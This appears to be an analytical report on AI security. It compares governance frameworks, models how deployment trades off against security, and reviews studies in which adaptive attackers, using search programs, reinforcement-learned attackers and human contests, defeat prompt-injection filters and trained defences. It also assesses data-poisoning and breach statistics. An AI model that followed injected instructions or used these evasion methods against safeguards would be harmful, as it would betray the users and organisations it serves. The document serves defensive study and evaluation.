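|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Give the origin of data as much weight as that of software and hardware | Tell users its purpose and limits; examine how suppliers trained and tested it | Map network traffic; monitor suppliers' risks | No |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Record where training data came from, including the address and date for public web data | Test before release; publish hashes of model components | Keep an inventory; separate development from other systems; prepare incident and recovery plans | No, unless a contract or law requires it |
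| Article 15 | Where appropriate, prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning | The same for tampered pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality | Resist outsiders' attempts to alter the system's use, outputs or performance | Yes, for high-risk systems, once the duties apply |

The voluntary texts give more detailed instructions than Article 15, which requires a result but leaves the method open. For example, the UK code tells developers to record the source of scraped data. Article 15 names data poisoning as a threat but mentions no particular record or test.

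The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

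Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to either of the two main examples. The Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but exempts the detection of financial fraud, and a shop's support assistant isn't on its list of high-risk uses. The feature that ranks job applicants is on the list. Article 15 would bind the company that supplies the personnel software, while the retailer would have separate duties as its user, such as human oversight. A retailer without an inventory might not realise it had these duties.

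A voluntary text can still have legal consequences. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as the benchmark for reasonable care. Large customers can also require compliance with any of these texts by contract. Following EN 304 223 creates a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the EU lists the standard for that purpose in its Official Journal.

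The texts rest on expert judgement and consultation. NIST says more than 6,500 people joined the community that contributed to its profile, but Megas and colleagues describe setting the priorities as "a subjective exercise" based on observation and expertise. The UK code grew out of earlier official guidelines, studies of the risks and a public consultation, and EN 304 223 inherits that basis. Article 15 is a legal requirement and cites no evidence of its effect. None of this measures how many attacks an organisation would avoid by following the texts.

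The NIST draft doesn't put inventories first, either. For securing AI systems, it gives lists of software and services a moderate priority, below maps of network traffic and the monitoring of suppliers. This may be partly because the draft assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme.

### Choi's model of deployment and security

Choi (2026) makes a more formal argument for governance in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*. In the paper's model, a company chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. If a successful attack would do a lot of damage, a company with weak controls may do best to use AI less when a better AI model becomes available.

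Let a be how widely the company deploys AI, d its spending on security and c the AI's capability. Readiness, r, measures how well the company's staff and procedures are prepared to use AI. Loss severity, s, measures how much damage follows from a successful attack. The company's profit is

(c + r)a − a²/2 − [a / (a + d)] × (s × a × c) − d

The first term is the value of using AI, and a²/2 is the cost of reorganising work, which grows faster as deployment widens. The fraction a / (a + d) is the probability that an attack succeeds. It rises with deployment, which gives attackers more ways in, and falls with security spending. The damage from a successful attack is s × a × c. Damage depends on capability because Choi assumes that a company with immature controls gives a more capable system access to more data and more power to act.

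The company first chooses d. One more unit of security spending reduces the expected loss by s × c × a² / (a + d)², so it pays to keep spending until that saving falls to 1. This gives

a + d = a√(s × c), so d = a(√(s × c) − 1)

An attack then succeeds with probability 1/√(s × c), and the expected loss is a√(s × c). Adding the security spending brings the total security cost to 2a√(s × c) − a, and profit becomes

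(c + r + 1 − 2√(s × c))a − a²/2

An expression of the form ka − a²/2 is largest when a = k. The best level of deployment is therefore

a = c + r + 1 − 2√(s × c)

or capability + readiness + 1 − 2√(loss severity × capability). The formula holds when s × c is at least 1. Below that, the company spends nothing on security for AI and a different formula applies. The table uses a readiness of 5.

| Loss severity | Capability | Best deployment | Security spending | Profit |
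|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

At severity 4, raising capability from 1 to 4 reduces the company's best deployment from 3 to 2. The company cuts back because each successful attack would do more damage and defence costs more, even though the extra security spending lowers the probability of success from 1/2 to 1/4. Deployment recovers to 3 at capability 9, where the AI's greater usefulness offsets the added risk and security spending. In general, deployment falls with capability until capability equals severity, then rises. If severity is 1 or less, deployment never falls.

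Better containment, such as separating data and giving each system only the access it needs, lowers severity. The table suggests improving containment before buying a more capable model. A company that starts at severity 4 and capability 1 makes a profit of 4.5. If it upgrades the model first, profit drops to 2. If it improves containment first, profit rises to 12.5, and the upgrade then raises it to 18. These figures leave out the cost of improving containment, which Choi treats as the result of years of earlier investment. Reducing severity also raises profit more when the model is more capable, by 16 at capability 4 but only 8 at capability 1.

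Choi's model supports a narrower claim than "governance first". Choi uses "governance" to mean controls on what a system can reach and how far an attack can spread. An approval form or an audit would lower severity only if it led to such controls. The model also assumes that greater capability comes with greater access, so the effect does not occur when a company upgrades its AI model without widening that model's access.

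Choi extends the model to include damage to others, which gives a reason for binding rules. Suppose severity is 1 and capability is 4, and every $1 of damage to the company comes with $1.25 of damage to customers and partners. The effective severity is then 2.25, and the best level of deployment for society is 10 − 2√9 = 4. The company would choose 6 because it counts only its own damage. Instead of caps on deployment, Choi prefers rules that limit how far damage can spread, such as requirements to separate data. He also argues that forcing companies to spend more on security wouldn't necessarily reduce the damage after a break-in.

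These results come from a model, not from measurements. The numbers in the table are chosen for easy arithmetic, and Choi describes his own industry examples as illustrations. In the model, the attacker doesn't react to what the company does, AI doesn't help with defence, and no competitor pushes the company to adopt AI faster. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. He acknowledges that this finding is consistent with his main assumption but doesn't show that access grows with capability. No dataset records that relationship on a large scale. The model would fail for companies with high potential losses and weak controls if they kept steadily expanding their use of AI as it improved.

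### Compliance and effect

Critics of governance frameworks argue that they reward organisations for complying, whether or not attacks become less frequent or less costly. In *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), the law firm Goodwin Procter notes that customers, investors and regulators tend to view organisations that align with NIST's frameworks as more secure. This gives companies an incentive to align, but they can earn that reputation with documents. The retailer could complete its inventory, name an owner for every system and pass an audit of its paperwork while the assistant went on refunding the same fraudulent requests. A programmer could prevent most of the retailer's loss from prompt injection by adding the $100 refund cap, without consulting any framework.

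Broad frameworks also take time that staff could spend on such limits. The NIST draft has 106 outcomes to consider, and many of its entries say only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists ideas for more specific, risk-based guidance among the main themes of a January 2026 workshop on the draft.

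Defenders of governance reply that without an inventory of AI systems, nobody can measure whether a control works. Suppose the retailer introduces strict approval rules and recorded AI incidents fall from ten a year to six. The rules may have worked, or staff may have moved their work to personal accounts, where the retailer sees no incidents. It can tell which happened only if it knows how many systems are in use, including unapproved ones. An inventory also makes fair tests possible. With 20 similar assistants on the list, the retailer could add a new control to ten of them at random and compare their losses with those of the other ten. If it also recorded each system's access over the years, it would have the kind of data that Choi found missing.

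The reply shows that an organisation needs an inventory to measure effects across all its parts, but not that an inventory reduces harm. The retailer also doesn't need a complete list to act on a danger it already knows about. It can cap the assistant's refunds today and spend the following weeks looking for the second assistant in the marketing department. A more useful audit would count fraudulent refunds as well as signatures, so that an owner couldn't pass by keeping good records of a control that doesn't work.

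## Do trained defences hold when attackers adapt?

The AgentDojo benchmark is the basis for the estimate that a model trained like Meta-SecAlign would cut the retailer's yearly loss from prompt injection from $40,000 to about $5,200. AgentDojo's attacks use a few fixed wordings that are public, so people who build defences can look them up. The retailer would save that much only if its attackers used similar wordings and gave up when these failed.

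### Why old attacks make an easy test

Suppose 1,000 wordings would get the undefended assistant to pay a false refund, and researchers have published 100 of them. A developer trains the model until it ignores all 100. The training also blocks 850 of the others, leaving 50 that still succeed. A test on the published list gives an attack success rate of 0%. An attacker who picks from the 1,000 at random would need about 20 tries to find one that works, and fewer if the assistant's replies show him when he is getting closer.

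The two kinds of test measure different things. Let s(a) be 1 if attack a succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

fixed test = average of s(a) over a published list

adaptive test = maximum of s(a) over every attack that the attacker can find within a budget

A defence can bring the average down to 0 while the maximum stays at 1. The result against adaptive attackers also depends on how many attempts they are allowed, so it means little unless that number is reported.

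In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences, including detectors, warnings in the prompt and extra training, on two small models. They used 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, both with the original attacks and with attacks tuned to each defence. With no defence, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time on one model and 9% on the other. The tuned attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences. A detector from ProtectAI caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the tuned attacks on one model and 10% on the other.

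The attackers in this study could calculate their attacks using the models' weights, so they didn't have to practise on a live system. Few criminals have that kind of access to a commercial model. The models were also weak even for early 2025. The study shows that these defences can fail almost completely, but not how often they would fail in real use.

### Twelve defences and three kinds of attacker

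The largest test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences. Attack success against most of them had originally been reported as near zero. Nasr and colleagues presented the work at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

The researchers gave the attackers generous resources to find out whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort that would take.

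- A search program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write an injection, observe the result and revise it, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Where the defence was a filter, the program could also see the filter's confidence score.
- A second program trained an attacking language model by reinforcement learning. For each case, the attacker had 32 sessions of five tries, and it had a description of the defence.
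- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers also tried a gradient-based attack on one defence. The table shows the highest success rate among the automated attacks. For defences that wrap around a model, the AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type of defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting 99%, repeating the user's request 95%, RPO 98% |
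| Training | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, Meta-SecAlign 96% |
| Filters | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel 100%, MELON 89% |

The 96% figure for Meta-SecAlign is the share of scenarios in which the program found at least one injection that worked within 800 queries, not the share of hostile messages that get through. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the program typically needed 37 queries, between two and three times the 14 it needed against the same Llama model without the training. If the retailer's attackers were all this persistent, the method behind the $5,200 estimate would give a yearly loss of about $38,000.

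PIGuard held up best among the filters, but with it in place, Gemini completed 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

Together, the human contestants eventually beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Nasr and colleagues also recorded the share of all submissions that worked, which varied with the defence even though people beat every challenge. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and only 0.4% with MELON. In another, 28.8% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 43.7% with spotlighting. MELON made the first agent much harder to fool, but spotlighting seems not to have helped the second.

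Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with the history of image classifiers. Training classifiers on a fixed set of altered pictures gave little protection, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method, which generates new alterations as the model changes, gave a lasting improvement. Meta-SecAlign was trained on ready-made injections, so it resembles the older approach. OpenAI's IH-Challenge training is closer to the newer one, but it came out after the study, so how well it resists attackers this strong is still unknown.

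Later work has mostly agreed. In June 2026, *AutoDojo* reported that a filter that stopped every fixed attack let through 28% after a cheap program adapted the injections to the filter. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, also found current defences vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They consider defence more fundamentally difficult when the injected task resembles the user's own. The support assistant faces this problem every day, because both customers and attackers ask it for refunds.

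### Fifteen rounds against newer models

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested newer models with a much smaller budget. It set language models against each other in 21 simulated tasks, such as rating a supplier or answering support tickets without revealing a referral code. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and kept a record of all its earlier attempts. The defending model started each round with no record of the previous ones, as the retailer's assistant would if an attacker kept opening new chats. Each defender faced a mix of three attackers over 315 battles.

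| Defending model | Beaten in the first round | Beaten within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A company that allowed only one attempt per test would have concluded that two of these models were immune. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so it would probably have been higher in a longer test.

The averages also don't show how much results differed between tasks. When the task was to keep a password secret, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In a task where the attacker forged a message from someone in authority, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. The retailer can't tell from an overall score which model would be safest with refunds.

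The defending models could only produce text, not use tools, and most pairs of models had only five battles per task. Jain and colleagues also ran a public competition on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in which 21 teams submitted attacking programs and 20 submitted defending ones. With a limit of ten rounds, the attackers won about 20% of 17,584 battles. Most of the defences did well on harmless requests in a separate check, so they hadn't simply refused everything.

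### The effect of repetition

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a defence makes each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps a lot against someone who types each message by hand, but much less against a program that sends a thousand an hour.

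Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate attackers' success. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than it predicts. On three tasks, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers, but not others, a record of their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. With 15 attempts each, the attackers with a record won 13 of 36 battles, and those without one won none.

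The formula can also overestimate the danger, because some targets are harder than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of breaking half of the retailer's refund rules and no chance of breaking the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen rule succeeds is only 43% (0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)).

Both effects may have shaped Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat's summary of Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model), a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed 86% of the time. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than the average.

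### Signs of improvement in 2026

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly academic prototypes or small filters on models from 2025. Developers have since trained their main models much harder against injection, and their newest results are better.

| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, office agents | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 800 per scenario | 100% |
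| Nasr and colleagues, office agents | GPT-5 Mini | 800 per scenario | 75% |
| Jain and colleagues, text tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 7.9% |
| Anthropic, coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% |
| Anthropic, computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% |
| Anthropic, coding | Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Anthropic, coding | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

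The last two rows come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's system card of June 2026. They compare two models in the same test, so the fivefold drop is good evidence of progress. Comparisons between different cards are less reliable. For example, Opus 4.8 did worse at coding than the older Opus 4.6, perhaps because Anthropic had improved its attacks in the meantime.

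The meaning of a rate like 0.41% also depends on what it counts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very hard to fool. If it is the share of all attempts that worked, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of at least one success. A report is more useful if it gives both rates.

Anthropic ran most of these tests on its own models, so it has a reason to prefer tests that make them look good, but some of the evidence comes from outsiders. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. All of Peters-Gill and colleagues' attacks on GPT-5.5 failed, even without CaMeL, although the attacks weren't adapted to the model. Anthropic has also added a live bug bounty to its injection tests, inviting outsiders to break the model.

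Cheaper models are catching up too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly when it operated a computer through its screen, which is also where Opus 4.6 was weakest.

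Progress is uneven even within one developer's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The evidence points to a real improvement, at least for the best models in narrow settings such as coding. The evidence is much weaker for models that work through a screen, and weaker still for the small filters and prompt changes the retailer could add itself. The retailer's assistant isn't a coding agent, so the retailer can't assume the coding figures apply to it.

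### Whether layers add up

Companies often answer these results by adding more layers. Suppose the retailer puts three filters in front of its assistant, each of which misses 10% of injections. If their failures are independent, an injection gets past all three with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three miss the same injections, the second and third filters add nothing and 10% still get through.

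Most real stacks would fall somewhere in between, but even a partial overlap greatly raises the combined miss rate. Suppose 5% of injections are worded so innocently that every filter misses them, and each filter independently misses 5.3% of the rest. Each filter still misses 10% overall, but the three together miss just over 5%, about 50 times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent. An attacker who adapts will also look for injections in that 5%.

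Nasr and colleagues tested this directly by running several defences on both an ordinary Llama model and Meta-SecAlign, the version of it trained against injections. The second and fourth columns of results show what happens when the retailer adds a trained model to a filter or a hidden check.

| Added defence | Fixed attack, ordinary model | Fixed attack, trained model | Adaptive attack, ordinary model | Adaptive attack, trained model |
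|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 5% | 100% | 96% |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 4% | 99% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 31% | 6% | 94% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 33% | 4% | 82% | 82% |
| MELON | 23% | 0% | 95% | 84% |
| PIGuard | 1% | 0% | 61% | 64% |

Against the fixed attack, training alone cut the success rate from 35% to 5%, and adding it to most of the other defences cut their rates by a similar proportion. Against the adaptive attack, training made hardly any difference, except perhaps when combined with MELON. With PIGuard, attacks succeeded in 61% of scenarios on the ordinary model and 64% on the trained one, a difference that could be chance in a set of 80 scenarios.

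We can't tell from these numbers whether the layers failed on the same scenarios. PIGuard and the training together should let through 0.96 × 0.61 ≈ 59% if they were independent, and about 61% if they failed on the same scenarios. The measured 64% is close to both. The calculation with three filters would be wrong even if the filters were independent, because it assumes that each filter still misses only 10% when the attacker adapts to it. Three independent filters that each miss 90% would let through 73%.

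Stronger safeguards can do somewhat better. In Anthropic's screen-based test of Opus 4.6, adding safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, stopping about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On this question, the experiments are closer to the pessimistic answer of 10% than to 0.1%.

Layering models from different companies might help. Jain and colleagues saved the messages from 62 successful attacks and resent them to the original model and to the other two. The messages worked again on the same model 67% of the time, but on a different model only 12% of the time. Transfer from GPT-5.4 to Gemini was much more common, with messages working in 26 of 36 trials. A second company's model would therefore probably catch many reused attacks, but an attacker who could practise against both models together might still find messages that get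 past both.

Layers are more likely to fail independently when they work in different ways, as a filter and the $100 refund cap do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent research has converged on limits like this cap, which sit outside the model. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs because the team's attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

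### Attackers with limited time

Defenders reply that no criminal has 500 colleagues, a prize fund and 800 free attempts. A company can also ban people who keep trying. Suppose that each attempt on the retailer's assistant succeeds with probability p, and that the retailer notices each failed attempt with probability d and closes the account. The chance that one account succeeds before the retailer closes it is

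p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p = 1% and d = 10%, this comes to about 9%, far below the 63% for 100 attempts with no risk of detection. If the retailer notices half of the failures, the figure falls to 2%. So a modest detector can be useful even if a determined attacker could eventually beat it. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument. They consider filters a useful but limited component that blocks some unsophisticated attacks.

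But with d = 10%, an attacker with ten accounts again has a 62% chance. A shop gains little from bans if anyone can sign up with an email address, and more if an account requires a past purchase.

Attackers can also practise elsewhere. If the retailer uses an open model, a criminal can run the same model on his own computer without risking a ban. If it uses a commercial model, he could buy access and build a rough imitation of the assistant. The 67% success rate for repeated messages suggests that an attack prepared this way often works again, though he would have to guess the retailer's own instructions. The developer of a commercial model might notice him practising and close his account, but it would have to distinguish him from a researcher or a company testing its own product.

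A better argument for the defenders is that attackers may get no feedback. Someone who hides an instruction in a supplier's manual may never see how the assistant responds. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attackers with no record of the replies won none of their 36 battles. But a supplier who is also a customer could ask the assistant about his own product and see whether the refund arrives.

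There is little evidence from actual use. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher shared examples of apparent failures in Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed them to produce truly dangerous content. This is reassuring, but it concerns jailbreaks, not injections, and a company reviewing its own logs can miss the attacks that its detectors missed.

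Records of real attackers' behaviour would do more to settle the dispute than another laboratory test. A company with many assistants could publish how many attempts each suspected attacker made, how many attackers returned under a new account, and how many succeeded. If nearly all of them gave up within ten attempts, a defence that let through 1% of attempts would stop about 90% of attackers, and trained defences would provide much of the protection that fixed tests suggest. If programs routinely made hundreds of attempts, the results of Nasr and colleagues would be the better guide.

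If the retailer also ran a randomised trial of the trained model across its assistants, it would have to count every refund later found to be false, even if nothing looked suspicious when the assistant paid it. Laboratory testers could help by reporting how often attacks succeed within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and what those attempts cost. The retailer could then compare the cost of a successful attack with the $100 it would bring the attacker.

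## Where attacks on organisations' AI enter

In the retailer's invented figures, break-ins cost more than prompt injection, so a model that never followed a planted instruction would still leave four-fifths of the yearly loss. If most organisations resemble the retailer, spending on robust models would do little to reduce their losses, and passwords, cloud settings and software updates should come first.

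A counterargument is that organisations count only the attacks they notice. A break-in may end with locked files or a ransom demand, whereas a false refund looks like any other refund. If the retailer's staff notice both break-ins but only two of the eight false refunds, they will record the two kinds of attack as equally common. Someone who copies the payments company's classifier leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice or record that attack.

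### IBM's 2026 breach study

The best-known figures on entry points come from the *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, an annual study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors and analyses. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). These organisations come from 16 countries and 17 industries, and the study relies on interviews (SecureWorld, 2026).

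More than 20% of these organisations reported an AI-related breach, meaning an attack on an AI model or application. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, gives the share as 21%. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads, at 27% each.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the wider business, not from flaws in a particular model. Organisations that used open-source models had incidents at a similar rate to those that used a supplier's model. These findings and the LiteLLM compromise support the case for ordinary security.

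IBM's announcement says attackers came in through an API or connected application at 27% of affected companies, and through a misconfigured cloud service at another 27%. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, put the figure for these causes at about one in five, which is probably a mistake.

The percentages need care even in IBM's version. All 602 organisations had suffered a breach, so the 21% is a share of breached organisations. If one organisation in ten had a breach of this kind that year, about 2% of all organisations would have had an AI-related one. The percentages for causes are based on small numbers, since about 126 organisations had an AI-related breach and 27% of those is 34. Even if those 126 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 27% would be about eight percentage points either way.

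IBM's announcement doesn't say whether an organisation could name more than one cause. The two leading causes together account for 54% of AI-related breaches if each organisation named only one, but the share could be as low as 27% if the same organisations named both.

The trend is uncertain too. IBM (2025) was the first edition of the study to include AI, so there are only two years to compare. The share of organisations with an AI-related breach rose from 13% to 21%, but Help Net Security's *Average global data breach cost now $4.44 million* (2025) reports that another 8% in the 2025 study didn't know whether they had had one. If all of them had, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%. Some of the increase could therefore come from organisations getting better at noticing breaches.

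### Entry points and methods

An attacker who gets in through an ordinary weakness, such as a compromised API, may then attack the model itself. Suppose a thief steals a business customer's key to the payments company's fraud-scoring service and uses it for model extraction, sending 100,000 queries and building a replica of the classifier from the results. Better protection for the key would have stopped him, and a strict query limit might have too.

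This matters when deciding where to spend money. Imagine 100 breaches, of which 50 needed only a weakness in the surrounding systems, 20 needed only a weakness in the model, and 30 needed both. Perfect security in the surrounding systems would prevent 80, and a perfect model would prevent 50. Someone who knew only that 80 breaches involved the surrounding systems might wrongly conclude that a better model could prevent at most 20.

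The attack on the coding assistant Cline belongs with the 30, because the attacker needed both a planted instruction and weaknesses in the build system. The value of hardening models depends heavily on how common such combinations are, which IBM's published causes don't show.

### What the breaches cost

IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. The most expensive AI incidents were model inversion, at $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Baker Donelson also lists data poisoning and cloud misconfigurations among the costliest.

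The two attacks cost about $1 million more than an average breach, which would help the case for robust models if the type of attack explained the difference. But only some of the 126 organisations can have suffered each kind, and one large loss can sharply raise the average for a small group. If 11 organisations lost $4 million each and a twelfth lost $28 million, the average would be $6 million. Large organisations may also be more likely both to build their own models and to have expensive breaches.

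Joos reports another comparison, in which incidents involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million and those without AI cost $4.70 million. If these two groups together make up all the breaches in the study, the share involving AI must be

(4.99 − 4.70) / (5.33 − 4.70) ≈ 0.46

That is more than twice the 21% of organisations whose AI came under attack. The comparison therefore seems to use a much wider category, perhaps one that includes employees' unapproved use of AI, and the extra $630,000 doesn't measure the cost of an attack on a model.

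IBM has a commercial interest in these results. It sells security software and services, and the web page on inversion and injection costs ends with advertisements for its data-security products. High costs make such products look like good value, and the finding that problems lie in access, data and cloud settings gives customers a reason to buy them. The figures may still be accurate, but no independent study of similar size has confirmed them.

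### The claim that a quarter of organisations have suffered data poisoning

A different statistic suggests that attacks on AI itself are already widespread. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which runs the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published guidance on AI supply chains. It cited 2025 research which found that around 25% of organisations "had been a victim of AI data poisoning".

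The guidance doesn't name the research, but it is very probably a survey by the British company IO, formerly ISMS.online. A month earlier, IO (2025) issued a press release headed "One in Four Organizations Fall Victim to AI Data Poisoning". The year, figure and wording match.

The full results are in *The state of information security report 2025*, by the technology journalist Muncaster (2025). The market research firm Censuswide polled 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US. It asked what types of cybersecurity or information security incidents their business had experienced in the last 12 months, and 26% chose AI data poisoning. The published question doesn't define the term.

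A respondent could accurately answer "yes" only if their organisation had found altered data and established that someone altered it on purpose to change how a model behaves. The payments company would struggle to do this because the fraudster's 400 purchases pass its checks. When he later uses the pattern, the company would see only some missed fraud, which it has every month. The Australian Signals Directorate itself warns that poisoning can be hard to detect, particularly when the data was already compromised at its source.

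Few organisations seem to look for data poisoning. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, only 30% of organisations reported robust validation of training data, and 23% reported adversarial testing of their models. Yet 86% of the people in IO's survey felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning.

Other answers in IO's survey are also questionable. More respondents reported data poisoning (26%) than ransomware (19%), although ransomware victims almost always notice the attack. 71% said that a regulator or other authority had fined their business over data protection in the past year. In the 2024 edition, 0% reported no fine, which would mean that every business in the sample had been fined. Some respondents may have misread the questions or guessed.

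As a rough comparison, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) found that 43% of businesses had identified a cybersecurity breach or attack of any kind. It would be surprising if data poisoning alone had affected more than half that share. However, IO polled only people with security jobs, whose employers are probably larger and attract more attacks than the businesses in the government survey.

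A little arithmetic shows how little the 26% reveals. Let p be the true share of organisations that someone has poisoned, s the share of those that answer "yes", and f the share of the others that answer "yes" by mistake. Then

reported share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that s is 20%, because poisoning is hard to notice, and f is 26%. The survey result would be 26% if the true share were 2%, and 25% if the true share were 20%. With respondents this poorly informed, the result would be almost the same whether poisoning was rare or common. The survey is therefore equally poor evidence for the 25% claim and for the claim that poisoning is rare.

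IO sells software for complying with security standards, including one for AI, so it benefits commercially from concern about attacks. The same Australian guidance cites a survey in which 13% of organisations reported breaches of their AI systems. That figure matches IBM's for 2025, but the guidance omits the fact that IBM's figure covers only organisations that had already suffered a breach.

### Collections of AI incidents

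Researchers can examine individual cases instead of relying on respondents' memories, and they usually start with two public collections. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against machine learning and illustrates them with case studies of real incidents and researchers' exercises. The AI Incident Database records any kind of harm involving AI, whether or not an attack caused it, and much of its material comes from news reports.

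Huwyler (2025) notes in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* that ATLAS concentrates on malicious intent and largely leaves out failures without an attacker, such as biased decisions or a model that grows less accurate over time. Counting its case studies would therefore make nearly every AI problem look like an attack. Huwyler got a very different picture by classifying 133 cases that people reported to the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025.

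| Category | Cases | Share | Attacks on an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% | Some. The category covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, but also deepfakes, disinformation and unapproved use by staff |
| Unreliable outputs, such as invented facts | 36 | 27% | No |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% | Yes, by Huwyler's definition |
| The other six categories together | 9 | 7% | Some. They include poisoning, evasion and model theft, but also bias and drift |

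Huwyler gives no total for attacks on AI, but the categories give an upper and a lower limit. At most 97 of the 133 cases (73%) were attacks, because the other 36 were unreliable outputs. The lower limit is the seven supply-chain cases (5%), if all the misuse cases were deepfakes or similar and the last nine cases were bias or drift. The true share is probably nearer the lower limit, because someone who makes a deepfake of a politician is using an AI system more or less as intended, and the victim may not own any AI.

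The last row also bears on the claim that a quarter of organisations had found poisoned data within a year. At most nine cases in almost six months fell into the poisoning, evasion, privacy and model-theft categories combined. If the claim were true, more poisoning cases might have turned up, though companies have little reason to publicise such a discovery.

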